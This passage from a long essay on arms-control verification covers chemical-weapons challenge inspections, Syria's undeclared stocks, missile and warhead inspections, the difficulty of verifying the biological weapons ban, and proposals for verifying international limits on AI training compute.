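The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Eleven members can therefore let an inspection go ahead by abstaining, whereas under the nuclear test-ban treaty abstentions help to block one. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and can consider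 making it pay some of the cost.

### An imagined visit to a pesticide works

Suppose one country suspects that a private company in another is making sarin, a nerve agent, in one of the 40 buildings at a pesticide works. The inspection would follow *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. The accusing country first draws a line around the works on a map. The line must run at least 10 metres outside the buildings and not cut through an existing security fence.

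Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host country must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter. They can then watch the exits themselves and look inside departing lorries and tankers, but they may not search employees or their private cars. They can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

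The host may propose a different perimeter and negotiate for up to three more days, but it must give some access inside the perimeter the accuser requested within 108 hours of the inspectors' landing. Including the 12 hours' notice, the company could have five days to clean Building 7. That is a long time to remove barrels or documents, but perhaps not enough to remove every chemical trace. In the early 1990s, British chemists found the breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier.

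Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. They would look for things that a pesticide maker would struggle to explain, such as unusually well-sealed ventilation, reactors built to withstand hydrogen fluoride, or equipment for filling shells. They would also compare deliveries of raw materials with the amount of pesticide sold. Each clue might have an innocent explanation, so they would look for several that fit together.

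The company worries that a competitor might learn its recipe. Under managed access, it can remove papers from the offices, cover equipment and control displays, and log off its computers. The host can also ask the inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random. If they may choose 10 of the 40 and three contain evidence, they have a 59 per cent chance of entering at least one that does. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the question some other way, and it may not use these protections to hide a breach. Because the accusation names Building 7, inspecting a random selection of the other 39 would not settle it.

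The laboratory analysis can also protect secrets. The inspectors' instrument separates the chemicals in a sample, breaks their molecules into fragments and records the pattern of fragment masses. In "blinded" mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and reports only the matches. The inspectors would learn that a sample contained a sarin breakdown product, but not the formula of the company's new pesticide. However, the software will miss a nerve agent that nobody has added to the library.

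### The owner's rights in American law

The convention binds governments, so each one needs domestic law to give inspectors access to private property. In the United States, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough. For a challenge inspection, *22 USC 6725* requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, with sworn evidence and a specific description of the place to be searched.

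This standard protects owners well but could make it harder for another government to pursue an accusation. Its best evidence might come from an agent inside the company or an intercepted call, and it would have to let American officials put enough of that evidence before a judge. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, so a judge's refusal would not necessarily put the United States in breach, but the country would have to offer the inspectors another way to answer the question.

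*22 USC 6724* puts financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data off limits unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires access to them. Officials can order a company to provide samples, but they may not go to a laboratory abroad, so other countries would have to trust an analysis done in the United States. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law.

The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception. It lets the host protect sensitive installations during an inspection but obliges every member to permit the inspection itself. The American exception therefore undermines the procedure's main strength, that the accused state cannot veto an inspection,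 and any other government could adopt the same exception.

### A right that nobody had used by 2025

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members also did not request the convention's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use, in that period.

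The lack of challenge inspections may partly reflect successful deterrence, since a government that expects inspectors at 12 hours' notice might decide not to cheat. There would be no record of such a decision. But deterrence did not work on Syria, which used chemical weapons repeatedly while a member. The United States has also publicly accused several members of breaches, including Iran and Russia, without requesting an inspection of either.

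The accuser's own risks explain this better. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a plant is making nerve agent, and thinks inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if it is. It then has a 40 per cent chance of being proved right and a 60 per cent chance that the inspectors find nothing. If they find nothing, the accuser should still think there is a 67 per cent chance that the plant is making nerve agent, but the accused can cite the report to everyone who doubted it. The accuser may also have exposed an intelligence source, and it can expect a demand to inspect one of its own laboratories in return.

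Disuse makes these risks worse. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the first request would be a diplomatic event in itself, much like the IAEA's rare demands for special inspections. Practical arrangements have suffered too. By May 2025, OPCW records showed that 51 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Inspectors normally serve no more than seven years, and their only experience of challenge inspections comes from exercises.

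Member states have found less confrontational alternatives to challenge inspections. After the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to visit and analyse samples collected there, which required no access to Russia. Such visits can identify a poison but cannot show where it was made.

### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, nearly led the United States to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries helped remove and destroy the chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the facilities. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in the declaration.

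Member states never demanded a challenge inspection and instead created new bodies. One team questioned Syria about its declaration, and a fact-finding mission established whether attacks had taken place. Later investigators, who had to identify the perpetrators, found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. But the teams made slow progress on the hidden stock. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that only 7 of the 26 questions raised about the declaration since 2014 had been answered.

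*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an American law student's article, argues that a challenge inspection would have been the right response to the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after the attack. An inspection would have been safer and plainly lawful. But OPCW inspectors had visited one of the three sites, a research centre at Barzah, twice in 2017 and reported no violations. Another visit might have produced the same result, and governments that believed Syria was guilty had little reason to risk that.

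The breakthrough came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, when the new authorities opened sites, handed over archives and let inspectors interview weapons experts. Assad had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

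In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and the munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in early November a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

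Russia, Assad's ally, says it has "reasonable doubts" about the findings against his government and accuses the OPCW of politicising its work, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Syria's new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but the OPCW had questioned Assad's declaration for a decade before the new government existed, and its inspectors have now found bombs that the declaration left out.

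The account of Syria's chemical weapons may never be complete. Syria is still investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Its ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes have damaged the evidence.

In both Iraq and Syria, inspectors reported for years that the accounts had gaps. Most of the missing items in Iraq no longer existed, while those in Syria included usable weapons. Outsiders could not tell from the gaps alone whether weapons remained. The OPCW was right to refuse to call Syria's declaration complete, but its refusal did not bring the weapons to light. During a reflection period, monitors might have to leave such a question open for decades, until a government fell or an insider talked.

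### Missile inspections as routine

Soviet and American officers, meanwhile, were regularly visiting each other's missile bases, with little news coverage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Other teams checked the initial inventories and watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991.

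Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice of their arrival and named the base they wanted to see only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to get them there. Each country also kept up to 30 inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in the other country, because the first stage of a permitted Soviet missile closely resembled that of a banned one.

New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year at bases and other declared sites. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The hosts told them how many warheads it carried, then opened its nose. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

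| | INF Treaty | New START | Chemical challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed per side | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | 18 a year | No fixed limit |
| Where | Listed missile sites | Listed bases and facilities | Any location |
| Needs an accusation | No | No | Yes |
| Carried out | Hundreds | 328 | None by July 2025 |

The US State Department's count of 328 inspections covers both countries. Nearly all of them took place before March 2020, when the pandemic stopped inspections. The combined quota for nine years was 324, so the two sides were using almost every visit they were allowed.

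Both governments accepted these visits partly because neither had to accuse the other of anything. A Russian team that arrived in North Dakota was using part of its yearly quota, so the local commander had no reason to take offence. Each side also got information it wanted about the other's nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service quotes Senator Jon Kyl, who noted in 2009 that both countries would lose such information when the earlier START treaty lapsed. The inspections were limited to narrow questions at sites on an agreed list, so a host knew in advance what it would have to reveal.

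That last condition explains much of the difference from the chemical convention. During the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections of suspect sites anywhere, at any time. When the Soviet Union was willing to accept them, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to intelligence facilities and defence contractors, and the United States dropped the proposal. The same trade-off between transparency and security shaped the nuclear deal with Iran.

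Routine visits could show that a declared base held what its owner claimed, but inspectors could not use them to search for a secret one. The two governments left that task to satellites. Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap. A reflection period would need both kinds of inspection. To keep challenge inspections usable, its rules might give each party a yearly quota of visits to undeclared places, with the expectation that the parties use it. A party that made an unfounded request would then use up one visit and suffer very little embarrassment.

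The missile inspections had become routine, but Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no provision for a further extension. FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before the expiry, proposes using satellites for much of the work. Each country would open its silo doors or display its missiles' warheads at agreed times while the other's satellites passed overhead. FAS concedes that a satellite could not tell a warhead from a decoy, so the method would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads. There would also be no inspectors on site to use neutron detectors.

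### Answering one question and hiding the rest

If a future treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to know whether a sealed container held a real warhead or a dummy. A radiation detector could help, as it does when IAEA inspectors check containers of plutonium. But a detailed measurement would also reveal how the weapon works, which no nuclear power will show a rival and which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to share with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

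An information barrier is a device that takes a full measurement of an object but displays only whether the object passed. The detector and its computer sit in a closed box. The computer checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is suitable for a weapon, and whether the mass exceeds a set minimum. A green light means the object passed every test, and a red light means it failed at least one. The box then erases the data. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together and tried it on harmless radioactive sources.

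Each side has good reason to doubt a box that the other built alone, because the host fears a hidden transmitter and the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green. Once the box has been near a warhead, the host will not let the inspector take it home for examination. One remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Another is to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to check every component.

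In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector starts with one warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile without warning. The inspection must then show that a second object matches it. The apparatus sends neutrons through each object into a bank of detectors, which count how many get through at each point. The pattern of counts is like an X-ray picture and would reveal the warhead's design.

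To hide the picture, the host secretly preloads the detectors with counts. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish at about 5,000. The host preloads 1,800 at a point where a genuine warhead lets 3,200 neutrons through, and 1,000 where it lets 4,000 through. If the object is genuine, every detector ends near 5,000, give or take about 71 for random variation. The inspector knew that number before the test, so he or she learns nothing about the design from the readings.

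A host could try to cheat by adjusting the preloads to suit a dummy. If the dummy lets 3,700 neutrons through at the first point, a preload of 1,300 would bring the total to the expected 5,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, one for each object, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind which object. If the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead, it reads 4,500, and the correctly preloaded set behind the dummy reads 5,500. Both readings are about seven standard deviations from the expected total. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection once, but only about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it five times in a row.

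Researchers have tested zero-knowledge checks on stand-ins for warheads. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston distinguished different arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes without recording the arrangement they were meant to match. In 2018 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a different method, with high-energy X-rays and physical filters, to tell mock weapon materials apart by their isotopes. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tried a zero-knowledge check on a real warhead.

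An honest host also runs some risk, because if a genuine warhead is slightly out of line, the readings will no longer be uniform and the differences could reveal part of the design. The method can also only confirm that an object matches an agreed example. Inspectors could use it to verify that a country has dismantled a hundred real warheads, but not to find out whether the country has hidden another ten.

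## The biological weapons ban, which has no inspectors

Inspectors checking for warheads or nerve agents know what kind of object to look for. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides much less guidance, because members may keep any germ or toxin in amounts they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. A flask of anthrax bacteria that is legal in a vaccine laboratory would be illegal in a weapons programme. As IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, explains, the Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by intent but adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities for inspectors to use. The biological convention has no such lists and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an inquiry.

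### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the convention but broke it. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons in medical research institutes, alongside a separate military programme. The two eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong clue to reach the outside world came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a military laboratory there. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where the patients had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. The team estimated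 that less than a gram of spores had escaped. The evidence was convincing, but it existed only because somebody had made a mistake, and it depended on knowing where individual people had lived and worked.

By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had plenty of other information, but David Kelly (2002) recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* that it took a defector to get political leaders' attention. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had been a research director in Biopreparat and reached Britain in late 1989. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them, and Gorbachev invited their experts to visit. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed.

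The experts visited four institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were working on smallpox, and their superiors then denied it. In Leningrad, the hosts said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. A former deputy director of Biopreparat, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later defected to the United States and confirmed the deception.

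### Why the visits broke down

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to any non-military biological site and to discuss access to military ones. British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They found no conclusive proof, but at three of the sites they found signs of past weapons work, such as large production plants in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

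Russia never opened its military laboratories, which were the core of the programme. It also defined each site by its legal owner, so visitors who wanted to enter a suspicious building next door under a different owner had to give up a visit elsewhere. Russia also insisted on making visits of its own. In February 1994 a Russian team went to two American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to expose trade secrets, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Each government also had more urgent business with the others. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to his American counterpart about the visits and got no reply.

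The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places the teams saw, and Russia dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, but the teams could not establish whether Russia had stopped its offensive programme. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review by an American official, the US government judged in 2005 that Russia still had such a programme. In 2010 it found no sign that Russia's work had a forbidden purpose, and in 2020 it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed what it inherited from the Soviet Union. Since 2021 the US government has again accused Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

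### Why germs are hard to count

Unlike plutonium, bacteria grow back after a theft. If a population doubles every T hours, then after t hours

final amount = starting amount × 2^(t/T)

A bacterial culture can grow from a millionth of a gram to a kilogram in about 30 doublings, which take 15 hours at one every half-hour, provided the nutrients, oxygen and space last. No inventory could reveal the loss of a millionth of a gram, and destroying a stockpile proves little if somebody has kept a sample. Biology therefore has no useful equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity.

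The equipment is no easier to track, since the tanks that grow bacteria for weapons also make vaccines, pesticides and beer. In Iraq, the UN commission UNSCOM had to monitor breweries and university laboratories. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, by 1998 Iraq was declaring 91 biological sites and UNSCOM had tagged 1,335 pieces of equipment, with eleven inspectors doing the work.

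Iraq had a small biological industry, but the United States estimated in 2001 that its own relevant facilities numbered in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. At UNSCOM's ratio, 10,000 sites would need about 1,200 inspectors, equal to nearly half the IAEA's staff, for one country. That is affordable, but it would be harder to tell weapons work from legitimate research, because both use much of the same equipment. If inspectors wrongly suspected one innocent site in a hundred, they would have 100 false alarms in the United States alone, and would have to work out what the scientists intended in each case.

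### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001 members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, drafted a 218-page compromise. It would have required each member to declare certain facilities, including some that worked on defence against biological weapons. A small organisation would have visited some of the declared facilities at random, followed up doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected breaches at facilities and in the field.

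The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001 and said no changes could fix it. In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, justified the rejection by arguing that the Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model. The ingredients of nerve agents are toxic and corrosive, so relatively few plants make them, and those plants are recognisable. An undeclared one is therefore suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, so the declared sites would be close to a random sample of the possible ones, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those declared. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley added that inspectors might learn trade secrets or weaknesses in American defences against biological attack.

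Some made-up numbers illustrate his point about sampling. Suppose 10,000 sites in a country could be used for forbidden work, the government declares 50 of them, and inspectors visit five a year. The average site then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit each year, and a violator can lower that chance further by using one of the 9,950 undeclared sites.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that Mahley was using the wrong standard, because the negotiators' mandate was to strengthen the convention and did not require them to uncover every secret programme. They argued that the protocol should be compared with the convention alone, which provides for no visits and no investigation of facilities. A typical developed country would have had to declare only tens of sites, but negotiators had chosen the categories for their relevance. The United States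 had itself proposed mandatory declarations and short-notice visits in 1994. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks wanted to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text, although the Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected some of these states had backed it only because they expected the United States to reject it.

Mahley was right that the protocol would have had little chance of finding small hidden laboratories. The protocol's defenders have the better case on programmes like Biopreparat. The Soviet Union would have had to declare its huge institutes and accept visitors, or leave them out and explain the omission to governments with satellites. But a state willing to lie can give inspectors cover stories, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. Kelly doubted that any procedure devised by 2002 could establish whether Russia had given up its weapons.

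Weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials built a small plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and grew harmless bacteria in it, to learn whether such a plant would have a detectable signature. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats as saying that the United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations under the convention. The projects may well have been defensive, but a foreign inspector who found the Nevada plant would have had to rely on the builders' account of its purpose.

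That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year. Nobody has revived the protocol, though Klotz (2019) argued that governments should reconsider it.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a new working group. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the section on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover. The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) gives the dates of the group's last session as 7–11 December 2026. Agreement there would still leave the convention without inspectors, but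 Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if members failed to agree.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Bacteria multiply on their own, but somebody has to make or buy each kilogram of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow them. UNSCOM used this fact to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme, which Iraq had denied since 1991.

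The United Nations (2003) records that Iraq's former suppliers told the inspectors about its purchases. In 1988 alone, an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium. Iraq said it was for diagnosing disease in hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. That amount would have lasted them almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

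The packaging did not suit hospitals either. Medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in packs of 1 kg or less. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg, and one of the larger drums held enough to supply every hospital in the country for at least six months. The agency had also ordered few of the types that hospitals use, and none of the most common ones. Iraq called all this a one-off mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* reported that UN officials thought the excuses were "a joke".

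UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and put its conclusions to the government in February 1995. Iraq replied in March that it had only ever had ten people doing defensive research. On 1 July, after UNSCOM's accounting had exposed the production, Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August it admitted that it had weaponized them, because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel had fled the country and it feared what he might say.

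The inspectors could not confirm what happened to about 2,160 kg of growth medium, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group. That was about a twentieth of the 1988 imports, but more than ten years' supply for the hospitals. UNSCOM reported that it could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme because neither side of the calculation had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999). American searchers later found no biological weapons.

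Several unusual conditions made the discovery possible. Iraq bought its medium abroad, through one agency, before it had any reason to expect an investigation. Foreign suppliers had records and were willing to share them with a UN body. Inspectors could go anywhere and question the people involved. Above all, Iraq's legitimate use was tiny. If a country with a large drug industry used 5,000 tonnes a year and could account for it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 50 tonnes, more than Iraq's entire shipment.

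The method should therefore work best in countries with little biotechnology, and against programmes that need far more supplies than their cover story can explain. It would work less well against a government that had studied the Iraqi case and could make its own medium. The method could also extend to other supplies. Bostrom suggests that a few monitored firms should make DNA to order, which would create similar records and let the firms refuse an order before anybody used the DNA.

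### How small a programme can escape

Both the Soviet and the Iraqi programmes left evidence that outsiders could find, including purpose-built plants, bulk purchases and staff who might defect. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of detecting programmes on that scale, although detection took more than fifteen years in the Soviet case and the inspectors in Iraq had powers that few states would accept. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* estimates that even Iraq's biological programme probably cost only tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions each for its chemical weapons and its missiles, and calls it the most covert of them all.

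Below that scale, inspecting facilities largely stops working. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. After more than eight years and more than 10,000 interviews, the FBI concluded that a researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland had acted alone. He had died before any trial, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. A Soviet team had toured the same institute in 1991. If the FBI was right, no inspection of buildings could have distinguished this man's work from his colleagues'.

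It is somewhat reassuring that small groups have mostly failed with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain and nobody fell ill. The authorities found out only later. States have also shown less interest in these weapons than many people feared, and CBW Events (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit. Neither fact is a safe basis for a ban lasting thousands of years, during which the techniques will probably get easier.

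The size of a programme also limits the harm it can do only if the disease does not spread between people. Anthrax rarely does, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make more of it, which leaves more evidence. A contagious germ spreads after its release, so even a small programme can do great harm. A ban that inspectors can enforce only against large programmes therefore misses some of the worst cases, and Bostrom's argument for preventive policing is strongest in those cases.

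Watching for the disease itself is a less intrusive alternative. Laboratories can test a city's sewage for dangerous germs, and each sample mixes waste from thousands of people without identifying any of them. This can reveal an outbreak early enough to limit it, but too late to prevent the release. The method also depends on governments reporting what they find. Pearson and colleagues warned against making such reports compulsory to police the convention, because health monitoring relies on countries trusting that nobody will penalise them for disclosing an outbreak.

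## Proposals to verify limits on AI training

Training one of the most capable AI models still takes an industrial-scale facility, whereas a biological weapons programme can be small enough to escape inspectors. During training, computers run a model on vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure this work in arithmetic operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip they use as a reference, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 30,000 of these chips for about three months and draw roughly 30 megawatts of power.

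Researchers have worked out the arms-control model most fully for a pause on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mainly because of this need for equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which lists about a hundred separate policies. Nobody seems to have written anything comparable for a ban on settling other star systems.

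The equipment also comes from very few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors.

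A limit on training is a stand-in for a limit on dangerous abilities. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, still prefer limiting training, because tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, and a training limit takes effect before the model exists. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. The thresholds for the proposed bans range from 10^24 operations, in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 10^27.

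### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with the location of AI chips. Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This could start immediately, because it needs access but no new technology. Inspectors would count new chips at the factory and track each one to a registered building.

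A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracted the key could have another computer answer for the chip, so Scher and Thiergart think this method would probably need chips with better protection.

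### Finding out what the chips compute

A chip's location does not show what it is computing, so one proposal is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training. For each saved file, it gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, much as they would choose containers of plutonium to check, and a trusted computer repeats the calculation from one saved file to the next. If the results match, the developer did the work it declared.

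Inspectors then add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs used and subtract them from the total available. If too few hours remain for a forbidden run, the site passes. As with the accounts of a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error in a large total can be enough to hide a violation. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of their time over a year. The other 1 per cent is 1.75 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which is two and a half times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the same gap would hardly matter.

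Scher and Thiergart suggest making the unexplained hours less useful for training by limiting communication between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, while answering a user's question requires sending only a little text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will work for long, because newer methods of training large models need only about a hundredth as much bandwidth between sites.

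It is also unclear whose computer should repeat the work, since the developer fears theft and the inspector fears a rigged machine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. It would run the inspectors' tests on the developer's secret files and release only the results, as zero-knowledge checks on warheads also aim to do. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

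### How ready the checks are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods into six layers. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

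| Estimate by | Available now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites, intelligence and some chip security features | Reliable checks on data-centre computation, possible after five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, data taps and sensors, which violators could probably get around today |
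| Ansari | Inspections, coarse power monitoring and export controls | On-chip metering, which needs 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more years to spread |

These estimates agree more closely than independent ones might, because Scher helped write the Harack report and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the six-layer one. They differ most over new hardware. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused effort. Ansari's figures add up to about six to eight years for features inside the chips, which manufacturers must design into a new generation.

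Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Physical inspection is a large exception, since it is important to a treaty and available now. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that wanted a pause next year could station inspectors in every large data centre, as the IAEA did at North Korea's frozen plants. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could require the operator to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort. It would work, but it would also stop all lawful work at the site.

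The six layers are probably less independent than they look. If each missed half of all violations and the misses were unrelated, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. But a secret project with a small, loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence at the same time. These are also the layers that involve watching people. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use informants or interviews, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. Monitoring researchers would cover thousands of specialists, far fewer people than Bostrom's wearable tags would, but it goes well beyond counting machines.

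### Searching for undeclared data centres

All these checks apply to sites inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as forbidden training runs get smaller.

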